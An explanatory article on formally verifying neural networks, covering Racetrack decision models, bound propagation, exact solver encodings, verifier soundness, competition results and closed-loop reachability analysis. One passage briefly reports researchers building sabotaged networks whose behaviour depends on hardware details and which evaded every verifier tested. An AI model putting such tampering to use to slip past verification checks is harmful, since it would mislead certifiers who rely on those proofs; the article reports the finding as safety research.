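# Formal verification and visualisation of neural network behaviour, and the problem of verifying networks inside larger systems

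## What does it mean to verify a neural network's behaviour, and what does it mean to visualise it?

Verifying a neural network's behaviour means establishing, by proof or by a calculation whose error is known, whether the network satisfies a statement written down beforehand. Visualising its behaviour means turning data about what the network does into pictures that a person can search. Engineers want both because, although training often produces networks that work well, nobody can tell from a trained network's internal numbers when it will fail.

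### From a function to a policy

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, very often replacing it with zero if it is negative. With this rule, a unit with weights 1 and −2 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 1, because 3 − 2 = 1, and the inputs 1 and 3 into 0, because 1 − 6 is negative. Training sets the weights, and after training a plain network of this kind always gives the same output for the same input.

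Some networks do their work in a single call. An image classifier, for example, receives a picture and returns a label, and the label has no effect on which picture comes next. But when a network steers a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's position, which is part of the next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. A policy is a function that picks an action in each state of such a loop, where the state is whatever description of the situation the policy receives.

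### Racetrack

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game and became a standard test problem for automated decision-making. The German research programme Perspicuous Computing describes the rules on its page *Racetrack Variants*. A car drives across a grid between walls, from a start cell to a goal line. At each step, the policy chooses an acceleration of −1, 0 or +1 in both the horizontal and vertical directions, which gives nine options. The road is slippery, so the acceleration fails with a fixed probability, and the car then keeps its previous velocity. A run ends when the car reaches the goal line or hits a wall.

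One step with numbers shows how this works. Put the car in column 4, row 7, moving two columns to the right and one row up per step. Its position is (4, 7) and its velocity is (2, 1). Suppose that a wall fills row 8, just above the car, and that accelerations fail one time in five. The network returns the acceleration (+1, −1). Two things can happen:

- With probability 0.8 the acceleration works. The velocity becomes (3, 0) and the car moves to (7, 7), still on the track.
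- With probability 0.2 it fails. The velocity stays at (2, 1) and the car moves to (6, 8), which is wall.

No other acceleration would have made this step safer than (+1, −1). Six of the nine accelerations would certainly have put the car into the wall, since only the three that reduce the upward speed can keep it in row 7. The network returned one of those three. The remaining 20 per cent risk was unavoidable at this step, because a failed acceleration sends the car into row 8 whatever the network returned. If a mistake led to that risk, the network made it at an earlier step.

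Racetrack leaves out much of real driving. In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions?*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues divide automated driving into three stages: perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, and deciding how to move. Racetrack covers only the last. Its basic form has no traffic or weather, and the whole track is visible from above. Baier and colleagues call it a toy example, but defend it as laboratory conditions because it is small enough to study systematically and researchers can add the missing features one at a time.

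### Models, properties and traces

The rules above form a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of what follows each action. In Racetrack, a state is a position with a velocity, the actions are the nine accelerations, and the probabilities are the 0.8 and 0.2 from the worked step. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) uses a similar example, a robot crossing a grid with a hazard on it, to explain why the model separates two kinds of uncertainty. One is the controller's choice of action, and the other, represented by the probabilities, is what the controller cannot choose, such as noisy sensors or faulty hardware.

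A policy fixes the action in every state, which removes the choices from an MDP and leaves only chance. The result is a Markov chain, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, describes as an MDP with one choice per state. In the worked example, the network's output (+1, −1) selects one of the nine possibilities, leaving a single 80/20 split. Each policy produces its own chain from the same MDP, so two networks trained for the same track can have very different crash probabilities on it.

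A trace is a state-by-state record of one complete run. *TraceVis*, Perspicuous Computing's project page for a Racetrack visualisation tool, defines it as a run from a given start configuration until the car reaches the goal or crashes. Because of the noise, the same network produces many different traces from the same start.

A property, or specification, is a precise statement that the network or the system must satisfy. For Racetrack, one such property is "the car avoids the walls until it reaches the goal", and we can ask how probable it is that a run satisfies it. The robot example has a property of the same form. "The car drives safely" would be too vague to check. "The car never hits a wall" is precise, but it is a worse property because a car that never leaves the start line satisfies it.

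Model checking automates this exercise. Katoen's lecture slides, *Introduction to Model Checking*, describe it as a technique that systematically checks whether a formal property holds in a finite model. If the property does not hold, the model checker supplies a counterexample showing where the violation occurs, as the review *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* explains. For example, the single move from (4, 7) to (6, 8) is a counterexample that disproves the property "the car never hits a wall".

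Probabilities complicate this. A single crash does not refute the property "from this state, the car crashes in fewer than 30 per cent of runs". Three crashes in a row are reason to doubt it, but they do not refute it either. Settling the question requires either an exact calculation over the whole chain or a large sample of traces with a stated margin of error.

Racetrack also shows why demanding certainty can be a mistake. If a car starts from rest and every acceleration fails, it never moves. That run is very improbable but possible, so "the car always reaches the goal" is false for every policy, even the best one.

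### One decision or a whole run

People who set out to verify a network can mean either of two questions:

1. Is this single decision right, for all the inputs in some set?
2. Does the whole run go well?

In Racetrack, an example of the first is whether the network always returns one of the three accelerations that reduce the car's upward speed when the car is in row 7 with an upward speed of 1. This question concerns the network alone, one call at a time. On a grid, a program could try every such state. But a network that takes real numbers as input, such as a speed in metres per second, has infinitely many possible inputs even in a small range, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

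The second question also covers the consequences of the network's decisions, so a good answer to the first does not guarantee a good answer to the second. In the example of the car at (4, 7), the track could bend downwards, with a second wall filling column 9. After (+1, −1) takes effect, the car is at (7, 7) with velocity (3, 0). On its next step it can slow only to 2 columns per step, which still takes it into column 9. A crash is then certain, even though the network's decision passed the test about upward speed.

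Now take another network that returns (−1, −1) in that one state. If the acceleration takes effect, the car moves to (5, 7) with velocity (1, 0), and from there the network tries to brake to a standstill. The car reaches the wall only if four attempts in a row fail, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The crash probabilities of the two networks, from the same starting state, are:

- first network: 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1
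- second network: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.201

Both decisions pass the single-decision test. One leads to a crash every time, the other about one time in five.

The second figure is also the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from that state. Model checkers for MDPs can compute such optimal values because, as the Storm tutorial explains, their standard queries range over all policies. Comparing a network's crash probability with the optimal value helps to apportion blame. Of the first network's 100% crash probability, about 20 percentage points were unavoidable by the time the car reached (4, 7), and the other 80 or so come from what the network did next.

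The same gap undermines the usual way of scoring a trained network, which is to count how often its answers agree with an expert's. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a game in which a walker crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. A network that agrees with the expert in every state but one, where it steps towards a hole, has almost perfect accuracy but still plays badly. The damage from one bad state depends on how often runs pass through it, which accuracy doesn't measure. The paper argues for simulating whole paths and comparing the average rewards instead.

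Research has divided along the same line. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two separate venues for comparing tools. VNN-COMP, the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, collects benchmarks for checking a trained network against a specification. A category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, covers networks that act as controllers, where the specification concerns the states of the controlled system. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) also notes that VNN-COMP tools treat networks in isolation, while other researchers work on the safety of closed-loop systems. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, states that checking a network in isolation cannot establish that a control system remains safe over time.

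Verifying a neural network (NN) as part of a larger system is harder than verifying its individual decisions. The abstract of *TraceVis* (2021), the paper behind the visualisation tool, reports significant progress on individual decisions but states that "the verification of NNs as part of larger systems remains a grand challenge". The paper is from the October 2020 edition of ISoLA, a formal methods conference whose proceedings were published in 2021, so the remark describes the field in 2020.

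It is only partly out of date. A number of tools now analyse a network together with the system it controls. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, work with two properties of whole runs: every run must reach a goal set within a fixed number of steps, and no run may enter an unsafe state along the way. These are similar to reaching the goal line and avoiding the walls in Racetrack, except that they must hold for every disturbance within stated limits, with no probabilities involved. Their method improves on earlier solvers, but they still write, in September 2026, that scalability "remains the central obstacle", because the best solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and complicated physics of real autonomous machines.

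### Who asks

Three kinds of people ask these questions, and they need different things from the answers. The network's designer wants to know what to fix. If a car driven by the network crashes mostly when it starts from one corner of the track, the designer can train the network more in that corner. An analyst investigates what the network does, where it goes wrong and, if possible, why. A certifier has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to approve the system for use.

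A certifier will usually care most about whole runs, since a crash is an event in a run and matters to the public whichever call to the network caused it. Designers and analysts have to trace the crash back to the decision that caused it. The *TraceVis* abstract covers both needs. It lists human analysts and domain engineers as the intended users, and system approval and certification as a purpose of deep statistical model checking, which produces the tool's data by sampling a network's runs in an MDP.

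### What a picture is for

A modest track with 500 free cells and 25 possible velocities has 12,500 starting situations, and each can produce many traces because of the noise. A model checker can compute a crash probability for each situation, but a list of 12,500 probabilities is too long for people to read.

Visual analytics deals with this sort of difficulty. *Visual Analytics* (2010), a chapter from the European research project VisMaster, defines it as the combination of automated analysis with interactive visualisation to understand very large and complex data. A simple example is the map in Perspicuous Computing's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, which colours each cell of the track by the chance of reaching the goal from there. An analyst who sees a dark patch just before one bend, which an average over the whole track would hide, can select it and look at the traces that start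 there.

One aim in the chapter is to "detect the expected and discover the unexpected". Verification can only check a property that someone has already specified, so a picture can add to it by helping people discover the unexpected. But according to the chapter, when a person starts by exploring the data visually, an automated analysis has to confirm the resulting hypotheses. The dark patch, for example, might be a real weakness of the network, a place where every policy does badly, or the result of too few sampled runs.

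This suggests using visualisation to help people find out which question to ask and where the problem is, and verification to answer questions they have already asked, either for all cases or with a known error.

The division is plausible but not clean. A counterexample also identifies a place where something goes wrong, without any picture, and a picture contains only the quantities that its designer chose to draw. If a network returns the acceleration (0, 0) in every state, a car that starts from rest never moves, whether or not the accelerations fail. Its crash probability is zero from every cell, so a map of crash probabilities for cars that start from rest shows no problem anywhere on the track. An analyst would need a map of goal probabilities, or the traces, to notice that the car never reaches the goal. Only tests with people can show whether such pictures help analysts find problems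 they would otherwise have missed.

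## What can be proved about one network on its own?

A verifier can often prove that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in some set, even when the set is infinite. The user supplies the trained network, the set of inputs and a property the outputs must satisfy. In Racetrack, the set might contain every position within two cells of a wall, and the property might be that the network never accelerates towards that wall.

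Most tools search for a violation of the property. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define a query as a region of inputs together with a region of undesired outputs. The verifier has to decide whether any input in the first region produces an output in the second. Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

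### A network with two units

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a very small network. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the usual name for the rule that turns negative sums into zero. Suppose the property is that f(x) is at most 1.5 for every x from 0 to 2. This is true because f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A verifier has to prove it for all these values of x at once.

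The cheapest method is bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer, instead of a single value:

- x lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) does too.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- f(x) is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The calculation correctly shows that every output lies between −1 and 2, but the upper bound is too loose to show whether the output can exceed 1.5. It is loose because it combines the largest output of the first unit, which requires x = 2, with the smallest output of the second, which requires x to be at most 1, and these cannot occur together.

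The same problem occurs in real networks. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested a MathWorks library's interval bounds on 40 queries about ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The bounds proved none of the properties. The team's own tool, NNV, tracks how the values inside the network depend on the shared inputs. Its approximate mode proved 19 of the properties, taking less than a second per query on average.

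### Splitting into cases

In the example, the first unit's input is never negative, so the unit simply passes x on. The second unit's input, x − 1, can have either sign. Researchers call such a unit unstable. Splitting the problem at x = 1 settles which side of zero it is on:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0. Then f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 1 and 2, the second unit outputs x − 1. Then f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

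Together the two cases give a range of 0 to 1, which proves the property. The verifier has to keep the linear expressions so that the two x's cancel. With plain intervals, which don't record that both are the same x, the second case would still give an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly:

1. Compute bounds for the current case. If they exclude every undesired output, close the case.
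2. Otherwise, look for an actual input that violates the property. If one turns up, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable unit, split the case in two according to the sign of its input, and treat each half in the same way.

If the verifier closes every case, it has proved the property.

Some tools split the input range instead. In the example, splitting it at 1 and 1.5 is enough even for plain intervals, which give upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5 on the three pieces. This is practical with a handful of inputs, but not with the thousands in an image.

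The best tools also reduce the need for splitting by choosing better bounds. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is at least a(x − 1), so f(x) is at most x − a(x − 1). With a = 0, this bound reaches 2, which is too high to prove the property. With a = ½, it is at most 1.5, which proves the property without splitting, and with a = 1 it is exactly 1. In a deep network, the errors from these straight-line approximations build up from layer to layer, and the verifier often still has to split.

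### Exact encodings

Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer linear programming finds the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. For the example, write y for the second unit's output and add a switch d that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x − 1, y ≤ d, y ≤ x − d.

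If d = 0, these constraints force y to be 0 and x to be at most 1. If d = 1, they force y to equal x − 1 and x to be at least 1. So they describe the unit exactly, and a solver that maximises x − y finds the true maximum of 1.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which handles logical formulas that contain arithmetic, can do the same job. The formula requires that x is between 0 and 2, that either (x ≤ 1 and y = 0) or (x ≥ 1 and y = x − 1), and that x − y exceeds 1.5. The solver finds that no x and y satisfy it.

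Only unstable units need a switch, and each needs its own. Some methods therefore run bound propagation first to identify the stable units, which leaves the solver with fewer switches.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown" for a property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true.

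Plain intervals are sound but incomplete. They return "unknown" both for the true property that f(x) is at most 1.5 and for the false property that f(x) is at most 0.9, so the user can't tell from the result which property is true. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, but it isn't sound, because the search may have missed one.

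In theory, exact encodings are both sound and complete, and so is branch and bound given unlimited time. Soundness matters more to a certifier, because an unsound verifier may approve a bad network, while an incomplete one may waste effort by failing to approve a good one.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Each split doubles the number of cases the verifier may have to examine. With k unstable units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, or about a million for 20 units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and if all were unstable, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Bounds usually let the verifier settle a case long before it has fixed the sign of every unit, but nothing guarantees this.

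A deeper reason to doubt that a clever method will remove the problem is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark made from logic puzzles. Solving a puzzle means finding an assignment of true and false to a list of variables that satisfies a list of conditions. The benchmark turns each puzzle into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and no known method is.

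That applies to the worst case. The organisers recall that the first verification times for ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

### How far the tools have got

The 2026 competition compared 13 tools from 11 teams on 24 benchmarks in its main track and six in a second track. The 2025 competition had eight teams, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in the second, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The networks in 2026 ranged from about a hundred parameters, the values learned in training, to 138 million in VGG-16, a well-known image classifier.

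The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and uses integer programming for some smaller networks. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This includes all 1,080 queries from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with around 4,000 parameters each. Excluding that benchmark lowers the share to 91 per cent.

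The winner's results on eight of the main benchmarks, from the tables of Ladner and colleagues, show where the difficulty lies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, images | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
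| TinyImageNet, images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Challenging certified training, images | not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, images | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner easily handled the largest network in the competition, partly because some of its queries let only one pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, and their designers had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible, yet they account for more than a third of the 209 queries that α,β-CROWN left unresolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 and −1.

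A tool called SuperSimple provides a baseline for judging more elaborate methods. It searches for a counterexample, computes bounds without splitting, and then stops. It settled 1,551 queries, almost half, but only 544 of those answers were proofs. The winner produced 1,982 proofs, so most of them needed more elaborate methods.

These percentages compare tools and don't measure the share of real networks that someone could verify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a basic method could already verify, which makes it harder than a random sample. Entrants vote on which benchmarks count for the main track, and the winning team proposed seven of the 24. The benchmarks also change from year to year, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean progress. The organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks to track progress.

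### Wrong answers

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 penalties, which its developer attributes mostly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The organisers' table counts wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples together, so readers can't tell from it how many times a tool claimed to have proved a property that was false.

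Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no such check for a proof. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if its counterexample is valid. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed.

Some of ACT's proofs on the vision transformer benchmark may be incorrect. ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool claimed 123. The benchmark's designers had discarded most images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it received 10 penalties on other benchmarks and settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, so its 200 proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

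Some benchmarks test soundness directly. In the benchmark made from logic puzzles, the designer knows the right answers in advance. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark.

The case for checking verifiers' results is getting stronger as people start to write verifiers with AI tools. The developers of the runner-up, Vibecheck, produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it settled 3,108 queries without a penalty. The organisers' long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

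### More kinds of property, and repeated queries

NNV3, the version of NNV that Tumlin and colleagues released in September 2026, can verify properties and networks that most tools cannot. NNV represents a set of values by a centre, a list of directions from it, and linear limits on how far the values can vary in each direction. The new version applies this representation to video, to networks that operate on graphs such as power grids, and to uncertainty in a network's weights.

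Engineers often round a network's weights to save memory, so it matters whether small changes to the weights can alter its output. Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer of a handwritten-digit classifier vary by 0.2 per cent of the layer's range, roughly the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV3 proved for 69 of 100 images that no such change would alter the classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

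The tool can also check fairness, for example whether changing only a person's sex or another sensitive attribute could change the network's decision about them. On census data, two small networks passed this check for 87 and 89 per cent of the people tested. When the other attributes could also vary a little, these proportions fell as the allowed variation grew, to 22 and 27 per cent at the largest setting.

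For networks too large for a sound analysis, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. It samples the network's behaviour and computes a set that should contain the output for a new random input with probability at least 99.9 per cent, at a confidence of 99.9 per cent. It confirmed three properties of an object detector this way, in about two minutes each. The result is a statistical estimate rather than a proof, because the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs, and those inputs could be the dangerous ones.

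Tumlin and colleagues describe their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility. In the video test, for instance, NNV3 verified seven of ten four-frame clips. NNV3 does not yet support attention, the central operation in transformers.

Verification is often one step in a longer analysis that involves many similar queries about the same network, such as how far an input can change before the decision does. Existing tools start each query from scratch. To save time, Elsaleh and colleagues keep a record of conflicts, which are combinations of signs that the verifier has shown to be impossible for a given query. In the two-unit example, the verifier finds that f(x) cannot exceed 1.5 while the second unit's input is negative. That remains true if the next query covers only x from 0 to 1.5, so the verifier can skip the case. It might not remain true for a wider range, so they reuse conflicts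 only in queries that are at least as narrow.

In tests on three kinds of analysis, this made verification up to 1.9 times faster. That helps an analyst who runs hundreds of queries, but the worst case is still exponential.

### What the proofs cover

The most common property in these benchmarks is local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a chosen input gets the same label. For an image, this distance is usually the most that any colour value may change. The vision transformer queries allow a change of 1/255, one step on the usual scale of colour values. Each proof covers only the inputs near one image, and the label they share may still be wrong.

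The neighbourhoods can be extremely small. One benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly, and its descriptions give 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, as an example. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but a robot's camera will move much further than in that example.

Robustness can be proved over larger neighbourhoods if a network is trained for it, but such training lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained image classifiers with methods designed to make them provably robust. One of them labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove both correctness and robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66 per cent. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, labels 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

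Other benchmarks place simple constraints on the output. For example, an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life must stay within an expected range, or must move in the right direction as the readings change. A few benchmarks cover every state of a small control system, but their networks have only a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

### The network in the proof and the network that runs

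Most proofs are about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network in a product uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of the operations, which can vary between runs on parallel hardware.

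Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be unsound for the one that runs. They also built sabotaged networks whose behaviour depends on details of the hardware and software, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect it. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small, and a property that holds by a wide margin, as in the two-unit example, will probably survive them. But a proof is supposed to guarantee the property, and a certifier who can't rule out tampering has to take the attack seriously.

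The competition organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must respect the input limits exactly, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if the network's computed output also violates the property exactly. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

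Many devices use quantised networks, which store their weights, and often calculate, in a small number of bits. NNV3 can analyse the rounding of weights, which is part of the difference between such a network and the original, but it does not yet model fixed-point arithmetic, the whole-number calculation that quantised networks often use. Szász and colleagues see fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative to floating point because engineers can put a firm limit on its rounding error and include that limit in the proof.

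## Why does a proof about the network not become a proof about the system?

A proof about a network covers a single call, but a system calls the network repeatedly. A proof about the system also needs a model of the surroundings, a way to track the consequences of every decision, and a guarantee that the proof and the product use the same numbers in the same way. Engineers have difficulty with all three.

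### Many decisions in a row

The Racetrack track with 12,500 starting situations had only one car. With a second car, each situation has to describe both cars, so there are 12,500², or about 156 million, situations. A third car raises the number to about two trillion. This is called the state explosion problem. Each part added to the system multiplies the number of states, even if the network stays the same size.

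The pilot's choices also multiply the cases to verify. VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system made of nine small networks, which advise a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. The pilot can respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations, so ten seconds can contain up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of responses. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses the system as a benchmark for tools that verify networks in closed loops. Tools that can't cover every sequence may follow just one, with the pilot always picking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

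Most physical systems have continuous states, so a program cannot list them all. Tools instead compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system can be in after a given time. A tool starts from the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every output the network could give, uses that to compute a set that contains every next state, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the period the calculation covers.

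According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), exact reachable sets are intractable for nonlinear systems controlled by a neural network. Tools therefore compute somewhat larger sets, which is sound because they still contain every state the system can reach. But each step starts from the enlarged set computed in the previous step, so the errors can accumulate.

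### How the error grows

Suppose that the state is a single number x, such as a car's distance to the right of the centre of its lane. At each step the car moves to

x' = x − 0.5·N(x), where N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

One of the two ReLU terms is always zero, and N(x) = x. So x' = 0.5x, and the car halves its distance from the centre at every step. If it starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.001 of the centre after ten steps.

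Interval analysis gives a very different answer:

- x lies between −1 and 1.
- N(x) lies between −1 and 1.
- x − 0.5·N(x) therefore lies between −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

The range for the network is exact. The error comes from the subtraction, which combines x = 1 with N(x) = −1, although N(1) = 1. As in the two-unit example, the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

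The next step starts from ±1.5 and gives ±2.25. Each step multiplies the bound by 1.5, so after ten steps the bound is about 58, almost 60,000 times the true value. If the road ends at 3, the analysis reports a possible crash at the third step, although the car is never further from the centre than when it started.

Even a perfect proof about the network's output range may be useless for the system, because a proof that the car stays on the road must account for how the output depends on the input.

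As before, splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the error. In the example, 58 pieces are enough to keep the final bound within ±1. But with two variables that behave like this, it takes 58² = 3,364 pieces, and with 12 it takes more than 10²¹.

### Keeping the dependency

A zonotope is a set that describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same unknown stay linked. For x between −r and r, the usual zonotope method replaces ReLU(x) with x/2 plus an error between 0 and r/2, and ReLU(−x) with −x/2 plus another such error. Then

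- N(x) = x, give or take r/2
- x' = x − 0.5·N(x) = 0.5x, give or take r/4.

The two x's now partly cancel, as they should. The new bound is 0.5r + 0.25r = 0.75r, so it shrinks at every step and reaches about 0.056 after ten steps. That is still 58 times the true value, but it is small enough to show that the car stays on the road.

The method takes memory and time because every unstable unit adds an unknown at each step. The example has 21 unknowns after ten steps, and a network with 100 unstable units, called 50 times, would add 5,000. Tools can merge unknowns to save memory, but this loses some of the links.

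Star sets, which NNV uses, also put linear limits on the unknowns, so a tool can split them exactly where a unit's input changes sign. Two pieces are enough in the example, but in general each unstable unit can double the number of sets at every step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which store the on/off switches inside a single set. This set grows with the total number of unstable units over all steps, so the method also has a version that caps the number of switches and approximates the remaining units.

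A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that contains the error. It suits physical systems with nonlinear equations, such as those that include the sine of a steering angle. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's output with CROWN, a bound propagation method, and using Taylor models to follow the physics until the network is next called. More terms make the result tighter, but their number grows quickly with the polynomial's degree. A full polynomial in 12 variables has 455 terms at degree 3 and 6,188 at degree 5.

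Another way to keep the dependency is to analyse several steps as one problem. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls this symbolic reachability and the step-by-step kind concrete reachability. A solver given all ten steps of the example together, with exact encodings of the units, would find the true bound. But the problem would contain 20 units instead of two, with up to about a million combinations of signs instead of four. The paper names scalability as the main challenge for the symbolic method. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the same trade-off between computation and tightness, and uses the step-by-step method.

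### Results from the 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP's category for network controllers gives an idea of how far these methods get. In 2026, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the physics, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. Sasaki and colleagues report these results, in which "open" means that a tool tried and reached no verdict:

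| Benchmark | State variables | Network calls | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 5 s | proved by four tools |
| Cart with a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 20 s | proved by three |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 10 s | proved by three |
| VerticalCAS | 4 | 10 | 10 s | depends on descent rate and pilot |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1 s | proved by three, refuted by one |
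| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | 1 s | proved by two, open for one |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 2 s | refuted by three |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3 s | proved by three, one unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 5 s | proved by two, open for one |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 6 s | proved by two, open for one |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 40 s | open for two |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 10 s | open, except from a smaller initial set |

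At least one tool settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, counting the simplified versions of VerticalCAS. But the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and many networks in VNN-COMP are far larger.

Many of the proofs relied on splitting. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA needed 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six initial ranges to a hundredth of its width, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume.

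In cart-pole, where a cart balances a pole, the network runs every 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that running it this often makes the computed sets too loose. CORA succeeded after the initial ranges were shrunk to 40 per cent of their width, which left less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

They attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, but that can't be the whole explanation. CORA's reachable set grew out of control over time, although simulated runs looked stable, and such a set would make even a simple limit hard to prove. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear limit after halving the range of initial speeds.

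Training a controller on whole sets of inputs can make the loop easier to verify. For the navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way and just over two seconds to verify one trained on sets.

The 2026 competition reused the benchmarks from 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

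### Guarantees that run out

For the full set of initial states, the tools proved properties that cover between 1 and 20 seconds. In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the tools prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. By then the car in front is still moving at about 70 per cent of its initial speed, so the proof doesn't rule out a collision later in the braking.

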